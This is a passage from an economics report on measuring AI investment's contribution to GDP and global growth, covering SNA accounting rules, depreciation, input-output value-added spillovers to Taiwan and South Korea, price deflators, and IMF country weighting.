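So it matters how much of the computing goes to businesses, and sources disagree. The United Nations draft says cloud computing is mainly an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of AI computing currently goes to final users, because most companies outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt AI, but they acknowledge that no data on the split exist. The UN's description covers all cloud computing and is probably a better guide to what American data centers sell in the long run. The assumption that Carpinelli and colleagues make is reasonable for AI labs, since the computing a lab rents for training counts as investment.

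They also argue that the services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP each year as the spending on building them. They reason that a rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs about $190,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in around a year. The rents are list prices from October 2025 and assume the racks are never idle. Large customers with long contracts pay less.

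Actual revenue suggests that payback across the industry takes longer than a year. The three biggest American cloud businesses took in about $350 billion over four quarters, and that revenue was growing at well above 20%, according to the study. Growth of 25% would mean an increase of $70 billion in a year. The large technology companies in the same study had capital expenditures of more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the new data centers weren't open yet and Meta uses its own instead of renting them out.

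#### Leases and borders

Under the United Nations draft, a customer who rents a particular server for years counts as its owner if the contract gives the customer dedicated access and the customer bears the risk of operating the server. The server is then the customer's investment instead of the cloud company's. If both are in the same country, that country's total investment is the same either way.

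Ownership can determine which country records the investment. An American company's server in Ireland usually counts as Irish investment because the company's Irish subsidiary owns it. But if a company in the United States owns the server directly and only rents space in an Irish building, then under the draft the server counts as American investment and the hosting service as an Irish export. Cloud companies can also shift work between data centers, so according to the draft it can be hard to know which country produced a computing service.

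### What the 2025 revision changes

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the SNA on March 5, 2025 (IMF press release, 2025), and the recommended time for countries to adopt it is 2029–2030. The UN Statistics Division's implementation strategy aims for all countries to switch within those two years, but minutes of the ISWGNA, the working group of international organizations that oversees the manual, describe the dates as "only guidelines". The growth figures in the October 2026 WEO therefore come from accounts that mostly follow the 2008 rules or older ones. If countries switch in different years, their investment figures will be harder to compare for a while.

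The largest change for AI is in how data is treated. The 2008 edition counted a database as an asset but not the information in it, as Singh (2025) explains in slides for the UN Statistics Division. The new edition also counts the information if a producer uses it for more than a year. A table in the UK government report *Data investment in the UK, 2024* shows that the national accounts currently include software, databases and research, but not raw data.

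Companies rarely sell their data, so statisticians have to estimate what it cost to produce. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes how BEA plans to do this. BEA uses job advertisements and descriptions of the work to estimate the share of time people in each occupation spend producing data. The share is 90% for data entry clerks, 40% for data scientists and 10% for software developers, before adjustments to avoid counting research and software twice. BEA multiplies these shares by pay and scales up the result to cover other costs, such as computers and electricity.

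This gives $875 billion of investment in data in 2024, about 3% of US GDP. Counting it raises average annual growth from 2002 to 2024 by only 0.07 percentage point, from 2.14% to 2.21%. The effect is small because investment in data was already large at the start of the period. Its volume grew by about 4.5% a year, roughly 2.4 points faster than the economy, and at 3% of GDP that adds about 0.07 point to growth. The new rule will therefore make GDP noticeably larger but hardly change its growth. Most of this data has little to do with AI, since accountants and payroll clerks produce a lot of it.

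The United Nations draft treats AI as a special type of software. It creates a category called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report AI separately within it. If a company builds a set of training data for one model and can't reuse it, statisticians may include the cost in the model's value. Otherwise they record the data as a separate asset.

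The new line won't give an official figure for AI investment, because it will cover models and programs, while most of the money in the current boom goes into hardware and construction. A robot with AI inside it will still count as equipment. One participant in the consultation complained that the draft didn't explain AI services. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the editors proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about the cloud.

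The new edition also covers companies that, like Nvidia, design products in one country and have them made in another. According to an IMF article reposted by the business group EACCNY, national accounts should capture more of these companies' production and income. More of the value of an AI chip could then count as American. The example with the $40 million of design work suggests this could change the American contribution considerably, but it shouldn't affect the world total if Taiwan's statisticians make the matching correction.

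### Chips that wear out quickly

The "gross" in gross domestic product means that statisticians haven't subtracted depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they age. Subtracting it gives net domestic product (NDP). Under the 2025 edition, statisticians also subtract the depletion of natural resources, which makes little difference for data centers.

Depreciation matters more for AI than for most investment because the hardware has a short life. New chips do more computing for the same money and electricity, so the old ones lose value even when they still work, and the heat inside AI servers may also make them fail sooner. Suppose that servers last five years and data center buildings last 40, with each losing an equal amount of value every year. A company that spends $100 million on one or the other at the start of every year would get these results:

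| Year | Spending | Servers: depreciation | Servers: net investment | Buildings: depreciation | Buildings: net investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $20m | $80m | $2.5m | $97.5m |
| 2 | $100m | $40m | $60m | $5m | $95m |
| 3 | $100m | $60m | $40m | $7.5m | $92.5m |
| 4 | $100m | $80m | $20m | $10m | $90m |
| 5 | $100m | $100m | $0 | $12.5m | $87.5m |

GDP includes $100 million of investment every year, whether the money buys servers or buildings. By the fifth year, all $100 million of server spending replaces servers that wear out, so it adds nothing to net investment, while the spending on buildings still adds $87.5 million. Fast-wearing chips raise GDP more than NDP because GDP includes every replacement as new output but does not subtract the value lost as the old chips wear out.

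The same thing happens when the data center sells its services. Part of what customers pay covers the wear on the servers, but GDP already counted the servers when the company bought them. In the $150 million example, the servers depreciate by $20 million a year and the building by $1.25 million. If the services add $30 million a year to GDP, they add only $8.75 million to NDP. A $150 million building with no servers that added the same $30 million to GDP would add $26.25 million to NDP.

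Building the data center raised American GDP by only $60 million, but statisticians will eventually subtract $150 million of depreciation from American NDP, because an American company owns the whole data center. Taiwan and South Korea get their $90 million of GDP without later subtracting depreciation on the servers. The investment can still benefit the United States, but only if the data center's services earn enough to cover the imported part as well.

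Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that AI investment will raise net income much less than gross income in the long run, because companies have to keep replacing the equipment. They are less worried that the equipment won't pay for itself, partly because owners can move old chips to less demanding work, which could make a chip's economic life longer than its time at the technological frontier suggests.

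Nobody knows yet how long the servers will last, and their lifespan has a large effect on NDP. A $100 million batch loses an average of about $33 million a year if it lasts three years and $17 million if it lasts six. BEA's usual method for short-lived assets puts more of the loss in the early years. For software and data, Santiago Calderón reports a service life of five years and a depreciation rate of 33% a year on the remaining value, so $100 million of software is worth $67 million after one year and about $45 million after two.

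These assumptions don't affect the GDP that private companies produce, but they do affect the government's contribution, because statisticians value most public services at cost, including depreciation. A government data center that wears out faster can therefore raise GDP slightly.

The ISWGNA (2024) recommended treating growth in NDP as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", alongside growth in GDP. The IMF's 3.1% is growth in real GDP, so it includes spending on replacement servers in full.

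## How chip exports raise growth in supplier countries

In the $150 million data center example, Taiwan sold $90 million of servers, but its GDP rose by only $65 million because the servers contained $25 million of Korean memory. The example subtracts only one supplier, but real supply chains are longer. The Korean memory maker buys chemicals from Japan, the Japanese company buys fuel from another country, and some of the money may come back to Taiwan. Economists track these purchases with input-output tables, which record how much every industry buys from every other industry.

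### Why export revenue overstates the gain

Export revenue includes the cost of imported parts, while GDP includes only the value added at home. The difference matters most in countries that assemble or test products made largely elsewhere. AI-related exports equal 34% of GDP in Malaysia and 32% in Vietnam, according to the WBG Institute's *The Next Growth Model*, an episode in a World Bank series, but these figures don't mean that AI hardware makes up a third of either economy. Export revenue can even exceed GDP, as it does in Singapore.

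To get from exports to growth, an economist needs three numbers:

contribution to growth = exports as a share of GDP × domestic share of their value × growth in export volume

The contribution of AI-related exports to growth depends heavily on how much of the revenue is domestic value added. Suppose that Malaysia's AI-related exports grow by 20% in volume. If all of the revenue were Malaysian value added, they would contribute 6.8 percentage points to growth (34% × 20%), which is more than the 5.2% growth that the IMF forecasts for the entire Malaysian economy in 2026, as IANS reports. With a hypothetical domestic share of 40%, they would contribute 2.7 points.

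That share varies a lot along the supply chain. A company that makes advanced chips from silicon wafers usually keeps much more of its revenue than a factory that assembles imported parts into server racks. Two countries can therefore report the same rise in exports but get very different amounts of growth from it.

### Following the money through the suppliers

The standard formula is:

value added = v × (I − A)⁻¹ × f

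- f is final demand, such as a cloud company's purchase of servers.
- A is a table of input shares. Each entry gives the amount that one industry buys from another to produce a dollar of output.
- I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1 in matrix arithmetic. It has nothing to do with investment, which has the same letter in the GDP equation.
- (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, which bears the name of the economist Wassily Leontief. It gives the total output that each industry must produce for a dollar of final demand, including inputs, inputs to those inputs, and so on.
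- v is each industry's value added per dollar of output.

In a simplified world with two industries, Taiwan makes servers and parts, and South Korea makes chips. For each dollar of output, Taiwan buys 30 cents of Korean chips, leaving 70 cents of value added, and South Korea buys 20 cents of Taiwanese parts, leaving 80 cents. An American company buys $94 million of servers from Taiwan, an amount chosen to give round totals.

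| $ million | Output | Value added in Taiwan | Value added in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan makes the servers | 94.00 | 65.80 | |
| South Korea makes chips for them | 28.20 | | 22.56 |
| Taiwan makes parts for those chips | 5.64 | 3.95 | |
| South Korea makes chips for those parts | 1.69 | | 1.35 |
| All later steps | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Total | 130.00 | 70.00 | 24.00 |

The Leontief inverse gives the totals directly. Taiwan's output is 94 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.2), which is $100 million, and South Korea's is 30% of that, or $30 million. Multiplying by the value-added shares gives $70 million for Taiwan and $24 million for South Korea. Together they earn the $94 million the American company paid.

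Subtracting the cost of the chips from the price of the servers leaves $65.8 million for Taiwan, which omits the $4.2 million it earns by supplying its own chip supplier. The error is small in this example, but it grows when parts cross borders many times, as they do in electronics.

Real tables cover dozens of countries, each with dozens of industries, and the same formula works for all of them at once. But the formula starts from final demand, and most chip exports are not final products. Starting from each country's exports instead and adding up the results would count the Korean chip twice. Economists have developed ways to separate a country's exports into value added at home, value added abroad and amounts that appear more than once. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, bases the value-added exports in its *ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook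 2026* (2026) on one of these methods, by Borin and Mancini. It uses the results to map which economies supply most of the others and which buy from them.

### Figure 1.6 of the October report

Figure 1.6 in the IMF's October WEO is titled "Value-Added Spillovers from Technology Exports from Korea and Taiwan Province of China". It appears in a part of Chapter 1 about the sources of the world economy's resilience. The title indicates that the chart expresses spillovers in value added instead of export revenue, but it doesn't identify the economies that receive them, the year of the data, the method or the size of the effect. The IANS account quotes several of the report's numbers on AI trade but none from this chart.

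### What the tables miss

Statisticians need years to reconcile trade records, business surveys and national accounts from many countries, so even a new input-output table describes supply chains as they were some time ago. This is a serious problem for AI servers, which have changed quickly. In the example, Korean chips might now account for 45 cents of every dollar of Taiwanese output while the table still shows the old 30 cents. Taiwan would then gain about $57 million of the $94 million and South Korea about $37 million, but estimates based on the table would still be $70 million and $24 million. The total would be right, so this kind of error matters much more for estimates of who gains than for estimates of world GDP.

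Tables also group products into broad industries. AI servers are usually in the same industry as phones, televisions and measuring instruments, so economists have to apply that industry's average input shares to all of them. If phone assembly relies more on imported parts than server production does, the estimate for servers will be too low.

#### Factories that are already full

The formula treats input shares as fixed, so twice as many servers require twice as much of every input. It also doesn't account for shortages. A new chip factory takes years to build, so when orders jump, a memory maker already running at capacity can only divert chips from other customers and raise its prices.

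In the example, South Korea could supply the $30 million of chips by selling fewer to phone makers. The formula would still attribute $24 million of Korean value added to the American server order. That correctly describes where the server's value came from, but South Korea would have produced no more than before, so its real GDP would not have grown.

Input-output tables treat the equipment in a chip factory as investment by the chipmaker, so A, which includes only intermediate inputs, leaves it out. When a Dutch or Japanese company sells a machine to a Korean chipmaker, the standard method therefore attributes none of the value added from that sale to Korean chip exports, even if the chipmaker bought the machine only because of AI orders. An economist can add such purchases to final demand, but must separately estimate how many of them the AI boom caused.

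#### Prices that rise faster than volumes

Applying a value-added share to export revenue gives a poor estimate of growth when revenue rises because of prices. This is probably the biggest reason for caution in 2026, since the IMF attributes the growth of net trade in AI hardware to rising prices and not to volumes.

Suppose a Korean chipmaker exports $100 million of chips and uses $40 million of imported inputs. The next year it sells 10% more chips, and its revenue rises to $150 million because chip prices have gone up too. The inputs still cost the same per chip, so it spends $44 million on them.

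| $ million | First year | Second year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Value added with the old 60% share | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Actual value added in current prices | 60 | 106 | 46 |
| Real value added in first-year prices | 60 | 66 | 6 |

The old share understates the company's income, because almost all of the price increase is profit. It also overstates the contribution to real GDP by a factor of five. Only the $6 million counts directly toward the IMF's growth forecasts.

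The rest of the money is still a gain for South Korea. When a country's export prices rise relative to its import prices, it can buy more from abroad with the same production. Economists call this a terms-of-trade gain. *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific* (Gehrke 2026), a summary of the IMF's October report on the region, describes "sharp terms-of-trade gains for key technology exporters". These gains raise real income immediately but affect real GDP only through what people, companies and governments do with the money.

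Higher prices can't be the full explanation, however, because the IMF forecasts real growth of 10.7% for Taiwan in 2026, up from 8.8% in 2025. Growth that fast must involve a large increase in measured production, either because Taiwan is making more chips and servers or because its statisticians count better ones as more output. Gehrke's summary also mentions higher export volumes in the region. This is consistent with the IMF's remark about prices, which concerns net trade across many countries.

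#### Profits that go abroad

GDP includes everything produced in a country, no matter who owns the factory. Suppose an American company's plant in Malaysia tests chips and adds $40 million of value, of which $15 million goes to Malaysian workers and $25 million is profit. Malaysia's GDP rises by $40 million. Its gross national income, which subtracts income that goes to foreign owners, rises by only $15 million if the plant pays no local tax on its profit.

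AI hardware can raise GDP growth in Asia, but people in the supplier countries may not benefit to the same extent because some of the profits go to foreign owners. Malaysia and Vietnam depend heavily on foreign-owned electronics plants. South Korea and Taiwan have large chipmakers of their own, but foreign investors hold many of the shares and receive part of the dividends.

Where companies record their profits also affects the input-output table. A multinational company can charge its own subsidiary more for a part or a patent, which moves profit from one country to another without changing production. If it charges the Malaysian plant an extra $10 million for imported components, measured value added in Malaysia falls from $40 million to $30 million.

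#### What people do with the income

The basic formula counts the income earned along the supply chain but leaves out the effects of spending that income, such as when a Taiwanese engineer spends a bonus on a restaurant meal, the government builds a road with the extra tax revenue, or a chipmaker uses its profits to finance a new factory. In the example, if $30 million of Taiwan's $70 million were wages and workers spent 60% of them on Taiwanese goods and services with no imported content, demand would rise by another $18 million. Restaurants and shops would use some of that money to pay their workers, who would then spend part of their wages.

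Economists can include workers' spending by treating households as one more industry, which sells labor and buys consumer goods. The estimate then depends on assumptions about how much of their income people spend. It also depends on spare capacity, because a restaurant with no free tables or spare cooks will raise its prices instead of serving more meals.

Some of the effects are negative, because AI companies compete with everyone else for loans. Gehrke lists their bond sales, along with heavy government borrowing in the United States, Europe and Japan, among the reasons long-term government bond yields across Asia rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage point in 2026. A country with few chip exports pays the higher interest rates without getting the orders. Input-output tables don't include the effect of higher rates, so a chart of value-added spillovers can show a small gain for an economy that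 is worse off overall.

### Georgieva's ranges for Asia

On October 12, Georgieva called the AI boom a "demand shock, an investment shock" that could raise growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in advanced Asian economies and by 0.2 to 0.8 point in emerging ones, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). The same report quotes her as saying that the boom "is what is keeping the world economy growing" at roughly 3%.

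Geo News gives no year for these ranges and doesn't explain whether 0.5 to 1 point is the spread between individual countries or the uncertainty about the group's average. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) repeats the ranges without adding a period or a method.

The range more plausibly describes the average effect across advanced Asian economies in 2026 than the effect on each of them. The IMF classifies Taiwan as an advanced economy, so if the range applied to each economy, AI could account for at most 1 point of Taiwan's 10.7% growth. Taiwan would then have grown by 9.7% without AI, which isn't believable for an economy whose growth the IMF expects to fall to 4.3% in 2027. Taiwan makes up roughly an eighth of advanced Asia's GDP at purchasing-power weights, so if AI added 4 points to its growth, that alone would add half a point to the group's average.

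#### The same numbers in earlier IMF work

The ranges may not be about exports, because the IMF had already published very similar numbers for a different effect. The IMF's *Reinvigorating Global Growth through Productivity Reforms* (2025) put AI's potential boost to global growth at 0.1 to 0.8 percentage point a year in the medium term, depending on adoption. In *Shaping Asia's Future*, a speech in Bangkok on March 5, 2026, Georgieva (2026) again gave a figure of up to 0.8 point a year, which she said would depend on AI's effect on productivity and how it interacts with labor. Four days later, the IMF's *Coping and Thriving in a Fluid World* (2026) applied the 0.8 point figure to Asia "over the medium term".

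The closest match is a September article by the director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department (Srinivasan, 2026). *Asia's New Growth Challenge* puts the gain from AI and related technologies at 0.2 to 1 percentage point, which are the lowest and highest numbers in Georgieva's two ranges. Srinivasan describes these as productivity gains and compares them with the effect of a shrinking population, which is expected to reduce growth by about 0.3 point a year by 2050. For Asian countries with skilled workers, plenty of capital and strong institutions, he reports a model estimate of up to 1 point a year compared with a baseline without AI.

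Chip exports raise a country's growth through orders from abroad, while productivity gains raise it by letting the economy produce more once its own companies use AI. A country can have either effect without the other. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), investment provides most of the boost in the near term, and productivity becomes more important in the medium term.

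Georgieva described a demand shock, which is a near-term effect, but the history of her numbers suggests that they measure the medium-term effect. She may have had a separate estimate of the demand effect with similar results. It seems more likely that the ranges come from the productivity work and that she, or the reporters who summarized her remarks, linked them to the investment boom. If so, they describe extra growth per year over several years and can't be used to calculate what chip exports contributed in 2026.

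One IMF study gives some reason to doubt even this explanation. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses a model in which households of different ages save and work in a small economy open to world markets. In this model, advanced economies that are well prepared adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. Emerging economies adopt it later, and the higher cost of capital slows their growth at first. A boost of 0.2 to 0.8 point for emerging Asia could fit the model's later years, but a boom that Georgieva said was already under way does not fit.

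#### The regional outlook

The IMF published its outlook for Asia and the Pacific on October 15, three days after Georgieva's remarks. Gehrke reports that the IMF forecasts regional growth of 4.8% in 2026, down from 5.0% in 2025, and 4.4% in 2027. The IMF describes the AI boom as a large offset to the energy shock because demand for advanced chips, servers and data center construction is raising exports, investment and share prices.

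The regional report also forecasts that Asia will contribute 68% of global growth in 2026, and Srinivasan's September article puts the share at about two-thirds. These figures cover everything the region produces, including Indian services and Chinese consumer goods. Most of that growth would occur without an AI boom, so the figures are weak evidence of how much chips contribute.

A supplier's gain can also reverse. If the American company in the two-country example cut its server order from $94 million to $47 million, Taiwan's GDP would fall by $35 million and South Korea's by $12 million under the formula. The outlook lists a possible correction in the AI boom among the risks to the region, according to AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026). The economies that gained the most from rising orders would probably lose the most from such a correction,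 and where factories are running at full capacity, prices might fall well before production does.

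## Prices, country weights and the global total

Comparing AI's contribution with the IMF's 3.1% requires adjusting companies' spending on AI hardware for prices and country weights, as well as knowing where the hardware was made. The 3.1% is real growth, so price increases must be subtracted from the spending. It is also a weighted average, so a dollar of extra output counts for more in some countries than in others. Either adjustment can change AI's estimated contribution by a third or more.

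### What a component contributes to growth

Economists calculate the contribution of any part of GDP as:

contribution to growth = the component's share of GDP in the previous year × its real growth

Suppose that an economy of $30 trillion has $300 billion of AI investment, or 1% of GDP, and that this investment grows by 40% in volume. Its gross contribution to growth is 1% × 40%, or 0.4 percentage point. If $225 billion of the original investment was imported equipment, and these imports also grew by 40%, they subtract 0.3 point and leave a net contribution of 0.1 point. The United States had a quarter like this at the end of 2025, when technology spending grew strongly but its high import share offset the effect on GDP, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the opening chapter of the April WEO.

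The formula uses the previous year's share because growth compares this year's GDP with last year's. The tables in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which accompanied the same edition, contain growth forecasts for the main components of US GDP. Combined with approximate shares of GDP, they come close to reproducing the IMF's forecast for the whole economy:

| United States, 2026 | Approximate share of 2025 GDP | Forecast real growth | Contribution (points) |
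|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 68% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| Government consumption | 14% | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| Fixed investment | 21% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| Change in inventories | | | −0.2 |
| Exports minus imports | | | 0.0 |
| GDP | | 2.3% | 2.3 |

The IMF already expresses the inventory and trade figures as a percentage of the previous period's GDP, so they need no further calculation.

None of these rows is for AI alone. The 0.8 point for fixed investment includes houses, roads and trucks as well as data centers, and it is a gross figure because imports are subtracted in the trade row. AI investment could contribute more than 0.8 point if companies built fewer offices and factories than the year before, because that decline would offset part of AI's contribution to the total.

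### Taking out price changes

The formula uses growth in volume, but companies report spending in dollars. Statisticians convert spending to volume with a deflator, a price index for the product. If a cloud company spends $100 million on servers in one year and $160 million in the next, and server prices rise by 25%, the volume of investment grows by 28% (1.60 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28). Less than half of the extra $60 million counts as extra investment in real GDP. If prices had risen by 60%, the same spending would have meant no growth in real investment.

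This matters in 2026 because memory chips have become much more expensive. The October WEO notes that their cost has begun to show up in consumer goods prices in some advanced economies. Data center buyers pay the higher prices too, so the record spending figures in headlines include them.

#### Servers that keep improving

Changes in server prices are hard to measure when this year's server is a different machine from last year's. Suppose the old model cost $100,000 and the new one costs $150,000 but does twice as much computing. If statisticians treat the two as the same product, the price has risen by 50%. If they measure the price per unit of computing power, it has fallen by 25%, since $150,000 now buys computing that would have cost $200,000.

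To handle this, statistical offices can follow the price of one unchanged model while it stays on sale, then switch to its successor. They can also use hedonic pricing, in which they estimate from many models how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and then work out what the new machine would have cost last year. American statisticians have used hedonic pricing for computers since the 1980s, which is one reason official computer prices fell so steeply for decades.

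Both methods are harder to apply to AI servers than to laptops. A handful of companies buy most of the machines at prices they negotiate in private, and a chip that is four times as fast on one kind of AI model may be only twice as fast on another. If the cloud company's servers, which cost 25% more, are also 25% better, their quality-adjusted price hasn't changed and real investment has grown by 60% instead of 28%, even though the invoices are the same either way.

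The choice of price index can also keep imports from fully cancelling out investment in imported equipment. Suppose a country imports all its servers and pays $100 million for them one year and $110 million the next. Its statisticians deflate investment with an index that shows no price change, but deflate imports with one that shows a 10% increase. Real investment then rises by $10 million while real imports stay flat, so GDP appears to grow by $10 million although the country has produced nothing more. World real growth would also be a little too high if Taiwan adjusted its exports for quality more generously than the United States adjusted its imports, even though world GDP in current dollars would still add up.

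#### Why chained volumes don't add up

Prices also determine how much each product counts in total growth. Statisticians once used the prices of a single base year for a decade or more, which works badly for computers. Most rich countries now measure each year's growth with recent prices and multiply the annual growth rates together to produce what are called chained volumes.

Take an economy that makes servers and $900 million of other things a year. The other output never changes in price or volume. The number of servers doubles every year while their price halves:

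| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Price per server | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Server volume in year 1 dollars | $100m | $200m | $400m |
| Other output | $900m | $900m | $900m |
| Sum of the two volumes | $1,000m | $1,100m | $1,300m |
| Chained GDP | $1,000m | $1,100m | $1,210m |

In year 2, servers start at 10% of GDP and their number doubles, so they contribute 10 percentage points and GDP grows by 10%. The same happens in year 3, because servers still made up 10% of GDP in year 2 (200 × $0.5 million). Chained GDP is therefore $1,210 million, $90 million less than the sum of its parts. The sum is too high because it values every server at $1 million even after the price has fallen, which would put growth in year 3 at 18%.

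Dividing one chained figure by another therefore doesn't give AI's share of the economy. In year 3 it would give 33% ($400 million ÷ $1,210 million), but buyers spend 10% of GDP on servers. Contributions to growth avoid this problem because they start from the share in current prices. The simple formula is exact in this example and a close approximation for the United States, which averages growth at last year's prices with growth at this year's.

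A price rise has the opposite effect, but only in the following year. If AI investment is 1% of GDP and its prices rise by 50% with no change in volume, it contributes nothing to growth that year, but its share of GDP rises to nearly 1.5%. A 20% increase in volume the next year then contributes about 0.3 percentage point instead of 0.2. High chip prices in 2026 could therefore make AI's contribution look larger in 2027.

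Not every country chains its volumes. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists the year chaining began in Canada, France, Australia and many other countries. For China, it lists a base year of 2015 but no starting year for chaining. If electronics have become cheaper in China relative to other goods since then, 2015 prices give each additional device too much weight in Chinese growth.

### How the IMF weights countries

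Measured at purchasing-power parity, advanced economies accounted for 39.4% of world GDP in 2025 and emerging and developing economies for 60.1%. October's growth forecasts for the two groups were 2.1% and 3.7%, so they contribute 0.83 and 2.22 percentage points to global growth, which comes to about 3.1%.

The same multiplication shows how much each country contributes to global growth. The United States, with growth of 2.3% and a weight of 14.6%, contributes 0.34 point. India has a weight of only 8.2%, but its 7.0% growth contributes 0.57 point. Taiwan has a weight of about 1%, so its 10.7% growth contributes about a tenth of a point. Even if AI were responsible for all the growth in the United States and Taiwan, that would account for less than half a point of the world's 3.1%.

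The IMF also publishes the average weighted by market exchange rates, in a separate overview table in the October WEO. The United States has a much larger weight in that average. StatisticsTimes' *Countries by projected GDP* (2025), which uses IMF data from October 2025, puts the US share of world GDP at 26.1% when measured at market rates. The growth figures below are from the IMF's July update.

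| | Purchasing-power weights | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP, 2025 | $210.3 trillion (international dollars) | $118.2 trillion |
| US share | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Global effect of a one-point contribution to US growth | 0.15 point | 0.26 point |
| World growth, 2025 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| World growth, 2026 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| World growth, 2027 | 3.4% | 2.8% |

If AI investment adds one percentage point to American growth, it adds about 0.15 point to world growth weighted by purchasing power parity, the measure Georgieva was using, and almost twice as much to world growth at market exchange rates. World growth is lower at market rates because fast-growing economies such as India count for less. In April, the IMF's forecasts for 2026 were 3.1% at purchasing power parity and 2.6% at market rates.

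An advantage of purchasing-power weights is that most currency swings don't affect them. If the yen falls by 10%, Japan's weight at market rates falls too, even if its factories produce as much as before. But purchasing-power weights depend on international price surveys, and the IMF revises them when new results arrive, as it did in 2024. A revision can change the global growth figure even if no country's figure changes.

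### A dollar that counts twice

The two columns in the table imply almost the same GDP for the United States, about $31 trillion. An international dollar buys what a dollar buys in the United States, so the conversion leaves US GDP unchanged and raises the GDP of countries with lower prices. Finprom.kz's *Kazakhstan strengthens its position central Asia* explains that the same amount of money buys more goods and services where local prices are lower. Outside the United States, GDP is about $87 trillion at market rates and about $180 trillion at purchasing power parity, so the conversion roughly doubles the value of output there on average.

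This breaks the neat cancellation of trade in the $150 million data center. Suppose that a dollar of output counts as two international dollars in both Taiwan and South Korea, which is roughly right:

| Million | Value added in US dollars | Value added in international dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 |
| Taiwan | 65 | 130 |
| South Korea | 25 | 50 |
| World | 150 | 240 |

The $90 million of servers lowers American GDP by that amount as imports, but raises Taiwan's by 180 million international dollars as exports. The data center therefore adds 240 million international dollars to the world total, compared with 150 million if American factories had made everything. By the IMF's main measure, its contribution to global growth is 60% larger when the servers come from Taiwan.

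I don't think this extra 60% means much. Taiwan is cheap because of rents, restaurant meals and haircuts, while a server sells for about the same dollar price anywhere. A single weight for the whole country adjusts servers and haircuts by the same factor. That simplification is tolerable for comparing living standards or total output, but it overstates a boom whose gains in Asia come mainly from exports at world prices.

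World GDP is also 78% larger in international dollars than at market rates, so purchasing-power weights reduce both data centers' shares of the world total. The share is about 10% lower for the one with Asian hardware and 44% lower for an all-American one.

### Two rough checks on the global figure

The IMF has published no estimate of this contribution, so the two calculations below are this report's own. They show only the plausible order of magnitude.

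#### The increase in four companies' spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to raise their capital expenditure by about $330 billion in 2026, from $410 billion to as much as $740 billion. World GDP in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market rates:

$330 billion ÷ $118.2 trillion = 0.28%

That is about 0.3 percentage point of global growth, before adjusting for prices or displaced spending. The comparable measure is global growth at market exchange rates, which the IMF put at 2.4% in July, so the increase would be equivalent to about an eighth of it.

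Dividing the $330 billion by world GDP in international dollars gives 0.16%, which would be the contribution only if Americans produced everything the companies buy. If 40% of the value added is American and the rest comes from countries where a dollar counts as two international dollars, as in the data center example, the contribution is 0.25%. On this assumption, the choice of weights barely changes the result.

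Prices matter more. If the companies pay 15% more for the same things, their $740 billion buys only $643 billion worth at 2025 prices. The real increase is then $233 billion, or 0.20% of world GDP. The price rise removes almost 30% of the contribution because it applies to all the spending in 2026, not just the increase. Quality adjustment could instead raise the contribution, to 0.35% of world GDP if statisticians decide that the price of equivalent computing fell by 10%.

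The calculation leaves out several other things, with different effects:

| Omission | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Other buyers, including Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and governments | Makes it too low |
| Data centers that developers build and rent to the four companies | Makes it too low |
| Land, existing buildings and equipment unrelated to AI | Makes it too high |
| Plans that slip into 2027, and the use of the top of each company's range | Makes it too high |
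| Other investment that AI crowds out | Makes it too high as a measure of the boom's total effect |
| Extra consumption from AI wages and share prices | Makes it too low as a measure of the boom's total effect |

Crowding out could get worse if inflation persists. According to China Securities Journal, the IMF says central banks may need to tighten policy further if technology investment and commodity prices keep adding to inflation. Higher interest rates would discourage other projects.

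I'd guess the missing buyers are the largest omission. The figure of more than $2 trillion that 陈 attributes to the IMF may include much of their spending, but we can't calculate how much that spending rose without a matching total for 2025. I wouldn't be surprised by an answer of either 0.2 or 0.5 point.

#### Georgieva's ranges for Asia

The other calculation starts from growth instead of spending and uses Georgieva's ranges for advanced and emerging Asia. It assumes that the ranges are 2026 averages for each whole region, although they may describe medium-term productivity.

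Emerging and developing Asia has 34.8% of world GDP at purchasing-power weights. The IMF lists Japan separately, at 3.3%, and groups the region's other advanced economies with several European ones. South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand together have about 4.5%. Including Japan, advanced Asia has roughly 8%.

| | Share of world GDP | Boost to regional growth | Effect on global growth |
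|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Asia | 8% | 0.5–1 point | 0.04–0.08 point |
| Emerging and developing Asia | 34.8% | 0.2–0.8 point | 0.07–0.28 point |
| Total | 43% | | 0.11–0.36 point |

The 43% share looks about right, since the region's 4.8% growth and 68% share of global growth in Gehrke's summary imply a weight of about 44%.

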